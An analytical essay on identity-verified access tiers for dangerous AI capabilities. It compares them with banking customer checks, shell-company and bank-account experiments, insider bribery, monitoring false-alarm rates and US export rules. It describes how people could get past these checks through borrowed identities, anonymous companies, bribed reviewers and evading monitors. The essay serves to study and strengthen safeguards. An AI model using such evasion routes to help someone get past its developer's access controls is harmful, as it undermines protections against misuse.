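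Attempts to copy Claude have grown since February. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarises Anthropic's later accusations against seven laboratories. One campaign, which Anthropic linked to Alibaba, involved 151 million exchanges, more than nine times the February total. The laboratories also used stolen payment cards and API keys, so they took over other people's access as well as opening false accounts.

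Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the source of those accusations, also contains some evidence in favor of access tiers. It covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse it describes involved Anthropic's most capable Fable and Mythos models, which is what would be expected if restricting Mythos worked. However, these models were available for only part of the period, and the report covers only selected cases that Anthropic had noticed. It might not include someone who misused the models under a well-chosen borrowed identity.

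### Matching the defence to the fraud

Developers need different defences against lenders, forgers and thieves.

| Problem | Photo ID and live selfie | Hardware key | What else could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing lender | The lender passes | The lender can hand it over | One account per person, monitoring, penalties for lending |
| Stolen or invented identity | Should stop it, unless the forgery is good enough | No help, because the forger registers their own key | Confirming details with whoever issued the document |
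| Takeover | The owner has already passed | Makes stealing a login much harder | A new selfie when use of the account changes |

There is a strong case for using hardware keys to protect against account takeover. In *Fraudulent advertising and account integrity*, by the British communications regulator Ofcom, practitioners said that account verification and a second login step can dramatically reduce unauthorised access. This was their professional opinion of second steps in general, not the result of a trial of hardware keys. But a key should do better than a texted code because it doesn't depend on a phone number, so a thief can't get around it with a SIM swap.

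A security key does little to stop a customer who wants to share access. *Delhi Police bust Rs 70 crore mule account syndicate* (IANS, 2026) reports that in July 2026 police broke up a group that supplied bank accounts to fraudsters, and found 248 complete account kits, along with 38 SIM cards, 22 phones and 55 bank cards. Many of the kits were for company accounts, which police accused bank staff of helping to open. Banks often send login codes to a customer's phone, and suppliers who can hand over that phone could hand over a security key as well.

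Repeating the selfie check has a similar weakness. It would catch someone using a stolen identity, and probably someone who bought one from a seller who has since disappeared, but not someone who borrowed one from a person still willing to take the selfie.

Banks have responded to mules mainly by acting after the account opens. Business Standard's *RBI proposes temporary debit holds on suspected money mule accounts* (2026) reports that India's central bank has proposed that banks immediately hold fraud-linked money in suspected mule accounts and give customers 20 days to explain the transactions. Banks need to act quickly because stolen money sometimes stays in a mule's account for no more than 15 minutes, according to *Following the Fraud*, by the British defence and security think tank RUSI. An AI developer has even less time because it must stop a dangerous answer before the user reads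 it.

Developers can also make it harder to find someone with a suitable identity to lend by requiring a record of professional security work. Few people have one, while almost any adult with a passport can pass an identity check. OpenAI's Blue tier asks individuals for little proof of their job, so it is more exposed to borrowed identities than Anthropic's Red Team tier. The danger is limited for now because Blue gives little help with advanced attacks. If OpenAI gave Blue users stronger offensive capabilities without a better role check, a borrowed passport would become much more useful to an attacker.

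Anthropic's Red Team tier is harder to enter, but more people could lend their access, because any of the applicant's approved colleagues could share a login. In a survey that Cifas announced in May 2026, 13 percent of employees said that in the past year they had sold their company login to a former colleague, or knew someone who had. Cifas' headline describes all 13 percent as sellers, but the question also covered people who only knew a seller, and one seller may have many acquaintances. Still, an employer's approval of a team doesn't guarantee that only the team will use the account.

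## Shell companies, false credentials and insiders

The most powerful AI tiers admit only organisations, so someone who wants to misuse them needs a company, or a job at one. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) puts the price of a shell company at a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, and a customer can set one up online within days. Most shell companies are legal, but they become dangerous when nobody can trace them to their owners.

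### Asking for an anonymous company

FATF's standard requires that authorities be able to find out who owns a company. In practice this depends mainly on corporate service providers, the firms that form and sell companies. If they don't record who the customer is, usually nobody else does.

Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, tested firms that set up companies by posing as customers. They sent 7,466 emails under the names of 21 invented consultants to 3,773 providers in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and which identity documents the customer would need, but didn't buy any companies.

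Of the providers that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, meaning a notarised or certified copy of a government photo ID. Some of these asked for weaker evidence, but 22 percent of all providers that replied asked for no identity documents.

The researchers randomly assigned different versions of the email. In the control version, the consultant came from a rich country with little perceived corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. In the corruption version, he came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of a country such as Yemen or Lebanon and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions mentioned FATF's identification rule, warned of penalties, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality. The table shows the main results, excluding the separate US sample,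 as shares of all emails sent.

| Version of the email | Provider wanted no ID | Provider wanted certified ID | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |
| Mentions FATF's rule | 9.0% | 16.9% | 48.6% |
| Warns of penalties | 7.6% | 15.9% | 49.6% |
| Offers to pay extra | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |

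Providers were less likely to answer the riskier customers, but those that did answer hardly changed what they asked for. Of these, 34 percent demanded certified ID in the control group, 33 percent in the corruption group and 37 percent in the terrorism group. When the customer offered extra money, the share fell to 28 percent.

Most of the silence from firms that never replied probably had nothing to do with risk. When the researchers sent those firms a harmless follow-up asking only whether they were still in business, more than 90 percent ignored that too. If silence were usually a polite way of refusing a suspicious customer, the rules would work better than these figures suggest.

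The biggest surprise was that anonymous companies were easier to get in rich countries than in tax havens. A customer would have to approach an average of about 25 providers in tax havens to get an offer with no ID required, compared with 12 in developing countries and only about 8 in rich countries. No provider that the researchers approached in Jersey, the Bahamas or the Cayman Islands made such an offer. In the US sample, 41.5 percent of the providers that replied wanted no documents, and only 10 of 1,722 firms asked for certified ID. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), from the same research programme, also found tax havens more compliant than rich countries in an analysis of 1,639 firms.

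Findley and colleagues credit regulation for the nearly perfect records of several places that license company-formation firms and audit whether they collect identity documents. The United States did not regulate such firms. Poorer countries did better than rich ones, so the checks can't be very expensive to enforce. This is fairly good news for AI developers, because it suggests that checks on companies can work when someone inspects the people doing the checking, though so far the developers mostly inspect themselves.

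The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with more than 5,400 emails. The share of replies that asked for no ID rose from 22 percent in the first round to about 26 percent in the second. The share that asked for certified ID fell from about 25 to 14 percent, but outright refusals rose from about 27 to 37 percent of replies. Findley and colleagues call their conclusions tentative because the two rounds covered different pools of firms, but they found no sign that a decade of new ownership rules had made providers more careful.

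Both rounds measured what providers said by email. Some might still have asked for a passport before completing a sale, so the results may overstate how many anonymous companies a customer could have bought.

### Asking banks for an account

A launderer with a shell company still needs a bank account for it, and banks are much more closely regulated than company-formation firms. For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) therefore tested banks too. This time they registered a dozen real companies and sent more than 15,000 account requests to about 5,000 banks, chosen to represent every bank connected to the international payments network.

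FATF tells banks to examine riskier customers more closely, and some of the companies looked obviously riskier than others. *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, 2021) lists where they came from. Companies from Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh signalled a risk of corruption, and a company and a trust from Pakistan signalled a risk of terrorist financing. Others came from the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles, which are well-known tax havens. Australian and New Zealand companies served as the control. The emails also mentioned revenue of $500,000, $3 million or $30 million, to test whether banks took more risks for richer customers.

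They didn't, and they paid little attention to risk either. *Behavioral Institutionalism*, an early draft by Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021), reports that 22.7 percent of the requests got a reply. Banks were more likely to ignore or refuse the Pakistani entities and customers who insisted on secrecy, but they didn't ask risky customers for more proof of identity than safe ones. Before the results were in, the team asked 116 scholars to predict them, and most of the large effects the scholars predicted did not appear.

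According to ICIJ, about a third of the banks' replies that requested identification also did not specify that it had to belong to the beneficial owner, so the passport of an employee who filled in the form would have been enough.

The draft described banks as "remarkably insensitive to risk". In a later abstract published with their data, Findley, Nielson and Sharman call them "moderately responsive" to it, with small effects. The second description fits the refusals better. The experiment covers only the first exchange of emails, and a bank may check more carefully once it receives the documents. The results are therefore stronger evidence that banks use the same script for nearly everyone than that they would have opened accounts for terrorists.

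AI tiers avoid part of this problem because their rules require the extra scrutiny. An applicant for Anthropic's Red Team Access has to supply more evidence than one for Defense Access, even if the reviewer notices nothing unusual. However, the evidence required depends mostly on what the applicant wants to do and what kind of organisation it is. Two penetration-testing firms would have to meet the same published requirements even if one had well-known founders and the other had owners whom nobody could identify. To treat them differently, a reviewer would have to use judgement, which the banks in the experiment mostly failed to do.

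### What ownership registers verify

A developer could ask a company who owns it and compare the answer with a government register. This would help only if the register covered the company and someone had checked the entries.

The United States has mostly abandoned its register. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to create a federal database of company owners, mainly for law enforcement. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies from reporting. On 11 August 2026 it made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete the information Americans had already submitted (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners.

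The Treasury argues that the rule relieves millions of law-abiding business owners without harming national security. Twenty states and the District of Columbia disagree and sued on 27 October. They say the rule exempts 99.9 percent of businesses and that FinCEN plans to delete those businesses' data by February 2027, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026). The states have asked the court to stop the deletion while the case continues. The law firm Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* notes that the exemption remains in force for now and that it is unclear whether FinCEN has begun deleting records.

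For AI developers, the loss of the register matters more after an attack than before one. Suppose the police trace a harmful request to a verified account in the name of a Delaware company. They can no longer look up who claimed to own it, so they have to rely on whatever the company told its bank, its formation agent or the developer. Anthropic's published list doesn't include a company's owners, so the developer's file might not help much.

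Britain, by contrast, has required company directors and "people with significant control" to verify their identity since 18 November 2025. Its public register had long accepted whatever companies typed in, and Findley and colleagues found an owner named Jesus Christ whose country of residence was "Heaven". People with significant control are roughly equivalent to beneficial owners. They include anyone with more than 25 percent of the shares or votes and anyone who controls the company in another way, according to *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) by Companies House, the agency that runs the register.

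Compliance came late but is now high. At the end of June 2026, only 55 percent of directors and 42 percent of people with significant control had reported a verified identity (Geary 2026, *Millions of directors still unverified*). By 11 November, 88.1 percent of companies had met the requirements tied to their annual filing, and another 11.4 percent were on their way to compliance or enforcement (Salvador 2026, *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*). The June figures count people and the November figures count companies, so they don't show exactly how fast compliance rose. The first prosecutions came in September (Insolvency Service 2026, *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House*).

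The new checks should remove obviously false names such as Jesus Christ. ACCA's *Companies House identity verification* (2025), a guide from an accountants' professional body, sums up the question they answer as "Is this person who they say they are?" A real person who has agreed to pose as the owner can truthfully answer yes. Findley and colleagues argue that a proper ownership check confirms both who the person is and that they really own or control the company. Britain now checks identity for nearly every company, but it still relies largely on what the company declares about who owns or controls it.

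A developer can therefore learn from the British register that a company exists, how old it is, and that real people have put their names to it. This makes tracing easier, since investigators have someone to question. But the register is weak evidence of who will benefit from the company's access to a model.

### Proving that a firm does the work

The AI tiers also depend on verifying users' roles, which banks seldom do in depth. A bank may ask for a customer's occupation, but it rarely has to confirm that the customer is good at the job or allowed to do it. Licences for hazardous materials are a closer comparison.

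The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has repeatedly tested whether fake companies could get radioactive material that someone could use in a dirty bomb. In 2007 it reported that its investigators had obtained a licence for one such company from the federal regulator. They withdrew a second application, to a state regulator, after officials said they would visit the site. In 2016 GAO reported three more attempts, one of which succeeded. In 2022 it reported that two suppliers had accepted orders from investigators with forged licences.

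GAO's investigators obtained two licences in five attempts. Five attempts are too few to give a reliable success rate, and professional investigators may be better at deceiving regulators than most criminals. Still, some regulators approved a company that existed only on paper, even though they had strong reasons to be careful with radioactive material.

The tests also suggest that site visits and checks with the regulator work. A paper company would struggle to pass a site visit, and in 2007 the prospect of one was enough to end the second application. After the 2022 test, GAO recommended that suppliers confirm such licences with the regulator that issued them. The regulator will have no record of a forged licence, even one that looks perfect.

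Anthropic's published requirements follow the second lesson, though they don't include a site visit. Anthropic asks applicants to link to sources it can check independently, and the name on the evidence has to match the applicant's name. The table sorts these requirements by whether a stranger could confirm them.

| Role requirement | Can an outsider confirm it? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
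| Testing accreditation, or full membership of the incident-response forum FIRST | Yes, from the issuing body's public list | Who at the firm will use the model |
| Credit for a flaw in the CVE catalogue | Yes, if the public record names the firm | Whether the firm does this work regularly |
| Business registration at least one year old | Usually, from a company register | Who owns the firm and what it does |
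| Staff certificates in offensive security | Sometimes, from the issuer's directory | Whether the certificate holders still work there |
| Talks and published research | Yes | Whether the team has permission to test a given system |
| Redacted test report, statement of work or client reference | Not from a public source | Whether the document is genuine and complete |
| Advance permission for each test | No | Whether the team will ask every time |
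| Background checks and security controls | Mostly no | Whether the firm really does them |

The first two rows list the strongest credentials, because forging a certificate doesn't put an impostor in somebody else's registry. Applicants without a public record can more easily get in through the route for smaller firms, though the requirement that a firm be registered for a year gives a little protection against someone who registers a company after deciding to misuse a model.

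An in-house team may have only a redacted internal report to offer as evidence about itself. A well-known company can make up for this with its reputation, since an outsider can easily confirm that a large bank exists and probably has a security team. But the outsider still has to take the bank's word that particular people belong to that team.

Outsiders can't draw up such a table for OpenAI's and Google's top cyber tiers, because the companies don't say what evidence is sufficient. In biology, OpenAI checks affiliation and whether the research fits the institution. The organisation itself attests to its internal controls, but anyone can look up a university and read its researchers' papers. This public evidence is therefore better for old, visible institutions than for new ones.

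### Front institutions

A government that wanted dangerous biological capabilities could go beyond forging a certificate and set up a working laboratory with real scientists. Feldman and colleagues concede that their scheme is not a complete defence against "determined, well-resourced state actors" who establish front institutions. They think it helps mainly by deterring people who act alone and making misuse easier to trace. They add that anti-money-laundering work offers ways to detect even well-resourced actors behind complex ownership structures.

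The shell-company experiments give some reason to doubt that last point, and finance is a poor basis for confidence in it. Investigators sometimes trace who is behind such structures, but only if someone has recorded the real owner. Many formation firms didn't ask who that was, many banks didn't specify that they wanted the owner's documents, and the US government plans to delete part of its own records.

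A convincing front is harder to build in biology than in finance, though. A shell company needs no laboratory, staff or history. Feldman and colleagues would let a model's host consider whether an institution has a biosafety committee, receives federal research funding under established oversight, has complied with earlier rules, and already has a relationship with the host. A front would need years to build such a record, which should stop most criminal groups and make the attempt expensive for a state. Feldman and colleagues would also demand more for a model that can design whole genomes than for a small protein model.

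A state may not need a front company, because it could use a respected laboratory that does real research and recruit a few of its staff. Every document in the application would then be true. The sanctions lists that hosts are supposed to check would help only if the laboratory or its staff were already on them. Otherwise, a host would have to rely on monitoring what people do with the model and on warnings from intelligence agencies.

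The experiments also suggest a problem with Feldman and colleagues' idea that small firms could pay a third party to vet them. Company-formation firms are likewise paid by the customers they are supposed to check, and in the experiment they were less likely to demand certified ID when the customer offered extra. A paid vetter would have more to lose if hosts could remove it from their trusted lists, as the scheme allows for institutions. But the hosts would have to audit the vetter without waiting for a disaster to prompt them.

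### Insiders at the gatekeeper

Someone who can't pass an identity check may be able to bribe the person who runs it. According to the US Justice Department, for example, five TD Bank employees helped criminals open and maintain accounts that moved about $39 million to Colombia. In October 2024 the bank pleaded guilty to US charges over its failures to prevent money laundering and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties.

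In a separate scheme, a launderer moved more than $470 million through the bank and gave employees gift cards worth over $57,000, about 0.01 percent of that sum. He had little need to defeat the identity check, because employees who could see what he was doing kept processing his transactions. The bank's systems might have caught them, but according to the Justice Department, the bank left most of its transaction volume unmonitored for years.

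An AI developer has fewer people who can approve customers than a bank with over a thousand branches, which makes them easier to supervise. But each may control access to something more valuable than a bank account. If a single reviewer can approve a firm for the Red Team tier, bribing that reviewer could admit up to 75 users at once. Evidence from public registries helps here too, because a second person can repeat the check without relying on the first reviewer's judgement. A decision based on a phone call or a general impression is much harder to audit.

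### Insiders at the customer

An honest approved organisation can also employ a dishonest person. Suppose, for illustration, that one approved user in 1,000 misuses or sells their access in a given year. A team of 75 would then have a 7 percent chance of at least one case (1 − 0.999^75), and a team of 25 would have a 2.5 percent chance. A hundred teams of 75 would average seven or eight cases a year. The true rate might be far lower, but AI developers haven't published one, and checks on the organisation do little to reduce it.

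Some of Anthropic's rules limit how far access can spread inside a company. In its developer console, every administrator counts towards the limit on users at the two higher tiers, and if a company exceeds that limit, all its workspaces lose access until the number of users is back within it. These tiers also require the company to turn off API keys, which employees could otherwise copy and pass on. The rules make casual sharing harder, but they don't stop an approved tester from asking for help with an unauthorised attack.

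Background checks on staff are meant to deal with that person, but Anthropic leaves them to the employer. US laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens work under a stricter arrangement, the Federal Select Agent Program. According to Feldman and colleagues, the laboratory appoints responsible officials and decides who may enter, while the Justice Department carries out a security risk assessment of each person, so the employer isn't the only one vetting staff. Something similar might be practical for Specialized Access, which has at most 25 users per organisation and already involves the US government in reviewing applications. It would be much harder for the Defense tier, which has no default limit on users and accepts people worldwide.

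Even this kind of vetting mainly covers a person's past. Someone with no criminal record can become angry, indebted or radicalised after the check.

Vendors are another group of insiders. Anthropic tells outside firms that test a company's systems to apply for their own access rather than use the client's, and approvals don't transfer between organisations. Its rules for managed services also bar a vendor's clients from using the model directly. This limits the number of people with direct access but concentrates risk in the vendor. A leak at a testing firm with 50 clients could expose a more capable model and much about the clients' weaknesses.

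A dishonest insider risks more than someone behind a shell company, because their employer knows their name, address and work history, and they have a career to lose. Investigators who trace a harmful request to an insider's individual login have a named suspect almost at once, but if five colleagues share the login, the trace identifies only the firm.

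## Monitoring, reporting and removal after admission

An insider with a clean record can pass every admission check, so a company can only catch them by what they do afterwards. The fourth premise of the argument for access tiers is that users who have given their names are less likely to misuse a model, or easier to stop if they do. That premise depends on the company being able to catch misuse after admission.

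Banks have monitored named customers for decades, using software that raises alerts and staff who review them. El Harras and Salahddine (2025), in *Tracking financial crime through code and law*, reviewed 33 studies of the technology behind this work. They call false alarms a key challenge for monitoring. Machine learning is the usual proposed remedy, but they say that replacing the older rule-based systems with it is still more an aspiration than a reality.

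### What happens to 4.8 million reports

US firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions. These figures exclude alerts that banks reviewed and dismissed, so they can't be used to calculate how many alerts it takes to produce one report.

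FinCEN doesn't publish the share of reports that investigators use, but its figures for the FBI allow a rough lower bound. Across five FBI programmes, covering financial crime, terrorism, drugs, corruption and transnational gangs, about 20,000 of the year's suspicious activity reports, or 0.4 percent, included someone the FBI was investigating. Most reports probably never help an investigator, although the true share that do must be higher than 0.4 percent, because 464 agencies can search the database and a report may become useful years after a bank files it.

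The reports look much more valuable from the investigators' side. Agencies searched the database 63.9 million times in the year. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, searched it in 94 percent of their cases. In 88.6 percent of the cases they opened, the main suspect had at least one report on file. But a match doesn't prove that the report helped. Two-thirds of the suspects had a cash report, which banks must file even when nothing looks wrong.

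Only 11.7 percent of the IRS investigations began with a report from a financial firm. This figure matters more for access tiers than the 88.6 percent, because a tax investigator can use a report long after the crime and still recover the money, whereas preventing a biological attack requires a report that starts the investigation. The banks' record is therefore better evidence that reports help build a case than that they help stop a plot.

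The FBI's terrorism figures support the same conclusion. Reports from financial firms were linked to 15.1 percent of its active international terrorism investigations and 47.6 percent of those in its organised drug crime programme. Terrorism is probably the closer comparison for a biological attack. A small group may spend little, and its payments can look like anyone else's.

Banks may have filed some of the 4.8 million reports mainly to protect themselves. They can be fined heavily for failing to report a launderer, but usually face no penalty for filing a needless report. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in the 2025 fiscal year, including the TD Bank case. Nobody knows how many reports are defensive, but US regulators evidently think there are too many. In October 2025 they issued guidance to help firms cut unnecessary filings, as JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious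 Activity Reporting Requirements* describes. The 4.8 million figure doesn't reflect this guidance, which came just after the fiscal year ended.

### Why most flags are wrong

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose an AI company has admitted 10,000 users and one of them is a misuser. In a given month, its monitor has a 90 percent chance of flagging the misuser and a 2 percent chance of flagging each of the others. On average it flags 0.9 misusers and about 200 innocent users (0.02 × 9,999). The chance that a flagged user is the misuser is then

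0.9 / (0.9 + 200) ≈ 0.0045

or less than half a percent.

The monitor is still useful, because a flagged user has about a 1 in 220 chance of being the misuser, compared with 1 in 10,000 before the flag. If each flag takes half an hour to review, the company has to pay for 100 hours of review a month, which seems reasonable if the alternative is missing a bioweapon project. But the company can't simply suspend everyone it flags. If the false alarms fell at random each month, the monitor would flag about 22 percent of innocent users at least once a year (1 − 0.98^12).

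A second alarm, as accurate as the first, can help a great deal if the company investigates only users who set off both. How much it helps depends on whether the alarms are independent, meaning that an innocent user who sets off one is no more likely than other innocent users to set off the other.

| Alarms required | Innocent users flagged | Misusers flagged, on average | Share of flags that are right |
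|---|---|---|---|
| One | 200 | 0.9 | 0.45% |
| Two, where the second also goes off for half of the innocent users already flagged | 100 | 0.81 | 0.8% |
| Two, independent | 4 | 0.81 | 17% |
| Three, independent | 0.08 | 0.73 | 90% |

Two classifiers that read the same text would probably behave like the second row. A penetration tester who sets off one by writing an exploit will often set off the other for the same reason. A better second signal draws on different information, such as a login from an unfamiliar device, a request outside the user's declared project, or a warning from the user's employer. Verified tiers have an advantage in collecting such signals because an anonymous user has no employer on file and no declared project.

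Requiring more alarms before a review also lets more misusers through. The company misses 10 percent of them if it requires one alarm and 27 percent if it requires three. Where a single miss could be catastrophic, it may be better to review everyone who sets off any alarm and use the other alarms to decide whom to review first.

In the plan by Feldman and colleagues, signals about a researcher build up over time, and a person reviews the case once the signals pass a threshold. Where possible, the company that hosts the model does this together with the researcher's institution, which knows more about the research. Feldman and colleagues accept that hosts will have to tune the thresholds through experience, and they leave review deadlines and the appeals process to each host.

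Careful admission makes the flags even less reliable. In the earlier hypothetical credential check, about one admitted user in 160,000 was a misuser. In a group that size, the same single alarm would wrongly flag 3,200 people, and only about one flag in 3,600 would be right. This is partly good news, because there are fewer misusers to find, but a reviewer who has cleared 3,000 harmless virologists in a row may check the next one less carefully.

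All of this assumes that the 90 percent detection rate holds for real misusers. A company can measure how often its monitor catches its own testers, but a patient attacker who studies the monitor may evade it more often than they did.

### What an AI company can see

AI companies have a large advantage over banks because they can read the request. A bank may see that a customer paid a laboratory supplier $900, but not what the customer plans to make. An AI company can see the question about the virus, the follow-up questions, and the user's stated reason for asking.

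The company usually can't see what the user does with the model's answer. A tester could send the same request whether the exploit is meant for a practice network or a hospital's. The company sees more when the model carries out the work itself, because its logs can then include the commands and the target's address. A hospital's address would be a good reason to stop and ask questions, though it wouldn't show whether the hospital had agreed to the test.

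Banks also have more time to act than AI providers, who cannot take back an explanation of how to modify a virus once the user has read it. Banks can sometimes recover stolen money after it has been sent. In the 2025 fiscal year, people and businesses reported $362.6 million in stolen funds through a FinCEN programme for quick recovery. Its partners froze half of the money, and $95.5 million went back to the victims.

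Feldman and colleagues would hold a flagged output until someone has reviewed it. That seems practical for protein designs, since a researcher still has to test a design in a laboratory before it is of any use. The delay would be much more annoying for a security team responding to an attack.

If nobody notices the misuse in time, investigators depend on the records the developer kept. From a verified name, they can learn only that a person had access, so they also need that person's requests to connect them to an attack. Suppose someone asks a model about a pathogen in January and uses the answers in November. A developer that deletes its logs after 90 days could give the police a list of everyone who had access, but not the January conversation.

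Anthropic exempts some organisations' internal cyber work from data retention, which leaves a real gap in the evidence. The reason for the exemption is that a security team's logs can list its employer's unfixed weaknesses, and anyone who stole them would need little help from a model to attack the employer.

### Removing a user

In Feldman and colleagues' plan, the main penalty is loss of access. A researcher who lies about their work or tries to get round the safeguards loses their own access, and an institution that repeatedly vouches for such people could lose access for everyone there. Feldman and colleagues expect some companies to hesitate to cut off a customer, because the violation may be uncertain and a competitor may be willing to take the customer.

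Another drawback of a ban is that it alerts the user that someone has noticed. US banks may not tell customers about a suspicious activity report, so investigators can sometimes watch an account while its owner continues to use it. Waiting is riskier for an AI company that suspects a bioweapon project, because the model's next answer may be the one the user needs. The company could quietly restrict what the model will answer and call the police before closing the account, but this would work only if the user didn't realise that the new refusals were a response to suspicion.

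Verifying users' identities may also discourage misuse. Feldman and colleagues expect this because users would know that the company can trace their activity to them. But no developer appears to have published misuse rates for identified and anonymous users, so this effect remains mostly untested for AI.

### Warning other companies

A ban at one company does little if the user can open an account at another, so Feldman and colleagues proposed a shared list of banned users and institutions. To limit legal trouble, they suggest that hosts share only specific findings, such as a documented breach of the terms or a confirmed lie in an application, and not a vague distrust of a researcher.

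This protects innocent researchers, but it means other companies are warned only after one has confirmed a violation. Sharing information is often most useful earlier, when several companies each have a small suspicion about the same person.

US banks can share suspicions at that earlier stage. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets registered institutions exchange information to identify possible money laundering or terrorism, and protects them from lawsuits if they follow its rules. More than 7,200 institutions had registered by the 2025 fiscal year, up from about 6,100 the year before, according to an earlier FinCEN summary (2025).

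Most financial institutions seem to make little use of the legal protection for sharing information with each other. About 1,690 institutions mentioned such sharing in their suspicious activity reports in 2025, almost the same number as in 2024. The number of reports that mentioned it rose by 36 percent, to about 65,000, but that was still only 1.4 percent of all reports. Banks may share more than they write down, but legal protection doesn't seem to be enough to make sharing routine.

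AI companies don't appear to have an equivalent protection. If a company wrongly told its competitors that a scientist was planning an attack, the scientist could sue. Competitors that agree not to serve someone may also worry about antitrust law. Egan and Heim anticipated this problem for cloud companies in 2023, and recommended that the US government publish guidance on how those companies could share information without breaking antitrust law.

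Under section 314(a) of the same act, investigators can also ask financial institutions whether a suspect has held accounts or made transactions with them. In the 2025 fiscal year, 1,065 requests about 6,883 suspects produced more than 64,000 positive responses. A similar system for AI might be fairly easy to set up, because few companies offer the most capable models. It would also make good use of verified names, since searching for a suspect achieves little if users can sign up under any name. It would still miss a suspect who used someone else's account.

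### Customer checks for computing power

The law requires banks to monitor their customers and report suspicious activity, though sharing suspicions with other banks under section 314(b) is optional. The AI tiers are entirely voluntary, so a company can loosen its rules if they lose it too much business, and no regulator checks whether anyone reads the alerts. An AI company's incentives are almost the reverse of a bank's, because it loses revenue when it removes a customer and usually pays no fine when it fails to report one. It is therefore more likely to under-report than over-report.

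US attempts to require customer checks in AI have mostly concerned computing power. American cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting their advanced chips when Egan and Heim proposed one in 2023. The duty would begin above a threshold of total computing operations, which a cloud company can calculate from the chip-hours it bills. Cloud companies would keep records and report any customer who matched a high-risk profile set by the government.

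The US Commerce Department proposed something similar in January 2024. According to the law firm Baker Botts, cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, keep records, and tell the government when a foreigner used their services to train a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking. The proposal borrowed quite directly from banking. Its definition of a beneficial owner, in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, includes anyone who owns at least 25 percent of a customer.

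The department doesn't appear to have finalized this proposal. *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a guide to the rule by the identity-checking vendor VOVE ID, describes duties that the rule "could" impose.

Since then, the government has mainly used export controls from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which has long published know-your-customer guidance for exporters. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* reproduces a January 2025 rule that added a warning sign for cloud services to that guidance. The rule also put controls on some AI models' weights, the parameters needed to run a copy. BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

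A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) made "rigorous" customer checks a condition of some licences to export chips to China. The recipient must screen its users and prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips. The US government therefore relies on the recipient to decide who may use the chips, though the recipient has little reason to turn anyone away.

The most ambitious rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Until then, renting out computing power didn't count as an export under BIS opinions from 2009 and 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that nobody could have shipped to it without a licence. BIS (2026) said the new rule was meant to stop companies from getting around the shipping limits this way.

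Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the US interim final rule on remote access to GPUs. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of a measure called total processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

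*Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) points out that companies now have to understand who ultimately uses their computing power, as well as who buys the equipment. Not asking doesn't protect them, because US export rules treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. But the rule depends on finding a customer's real parent company, which the shell-company experiments suggest someone could easily hide.

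The rule does little to support access tiers, because it applies according to where a company's parent is based and how much computing power the company rents. A person in Ohio who asks a hosted model a hundred questions about a virus has no foreign parent company and uses a tiny fraction of the threshold computing power. The rule also formally repealed the 2025 controls on model weights, so US export law now restricts the models themselves less than those controls would have.

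### Is there a duty to check a model's users?

No law appears to require AI companies to verify the identity and profession of people who use their most dangerous capabilities. The two best-known state laws, in California and New York, instead require developers of the largest models to publish their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents to the state, according to KPMG. Developers file these reports after something has gone wrong, whereas a bank can file a suspicious activity report about a customer who has so far only behaved oddly.

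The New York law also leaves out many of the companies that would have to do the checking. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the law covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that only hosts someone else's model, or builds a product on it, isn't covered, even though it may be the only one that knows who the user is.

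The GUARD Act, a bill in Congress, would require anyone who uses an AI chatbot to prove their age. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act?*, the bill defines chatbots broadly enough to include customer support and AI search. It could make ID checks an ordinary part of using AI, but an age check would not stop an adult who wants to build a weapon.

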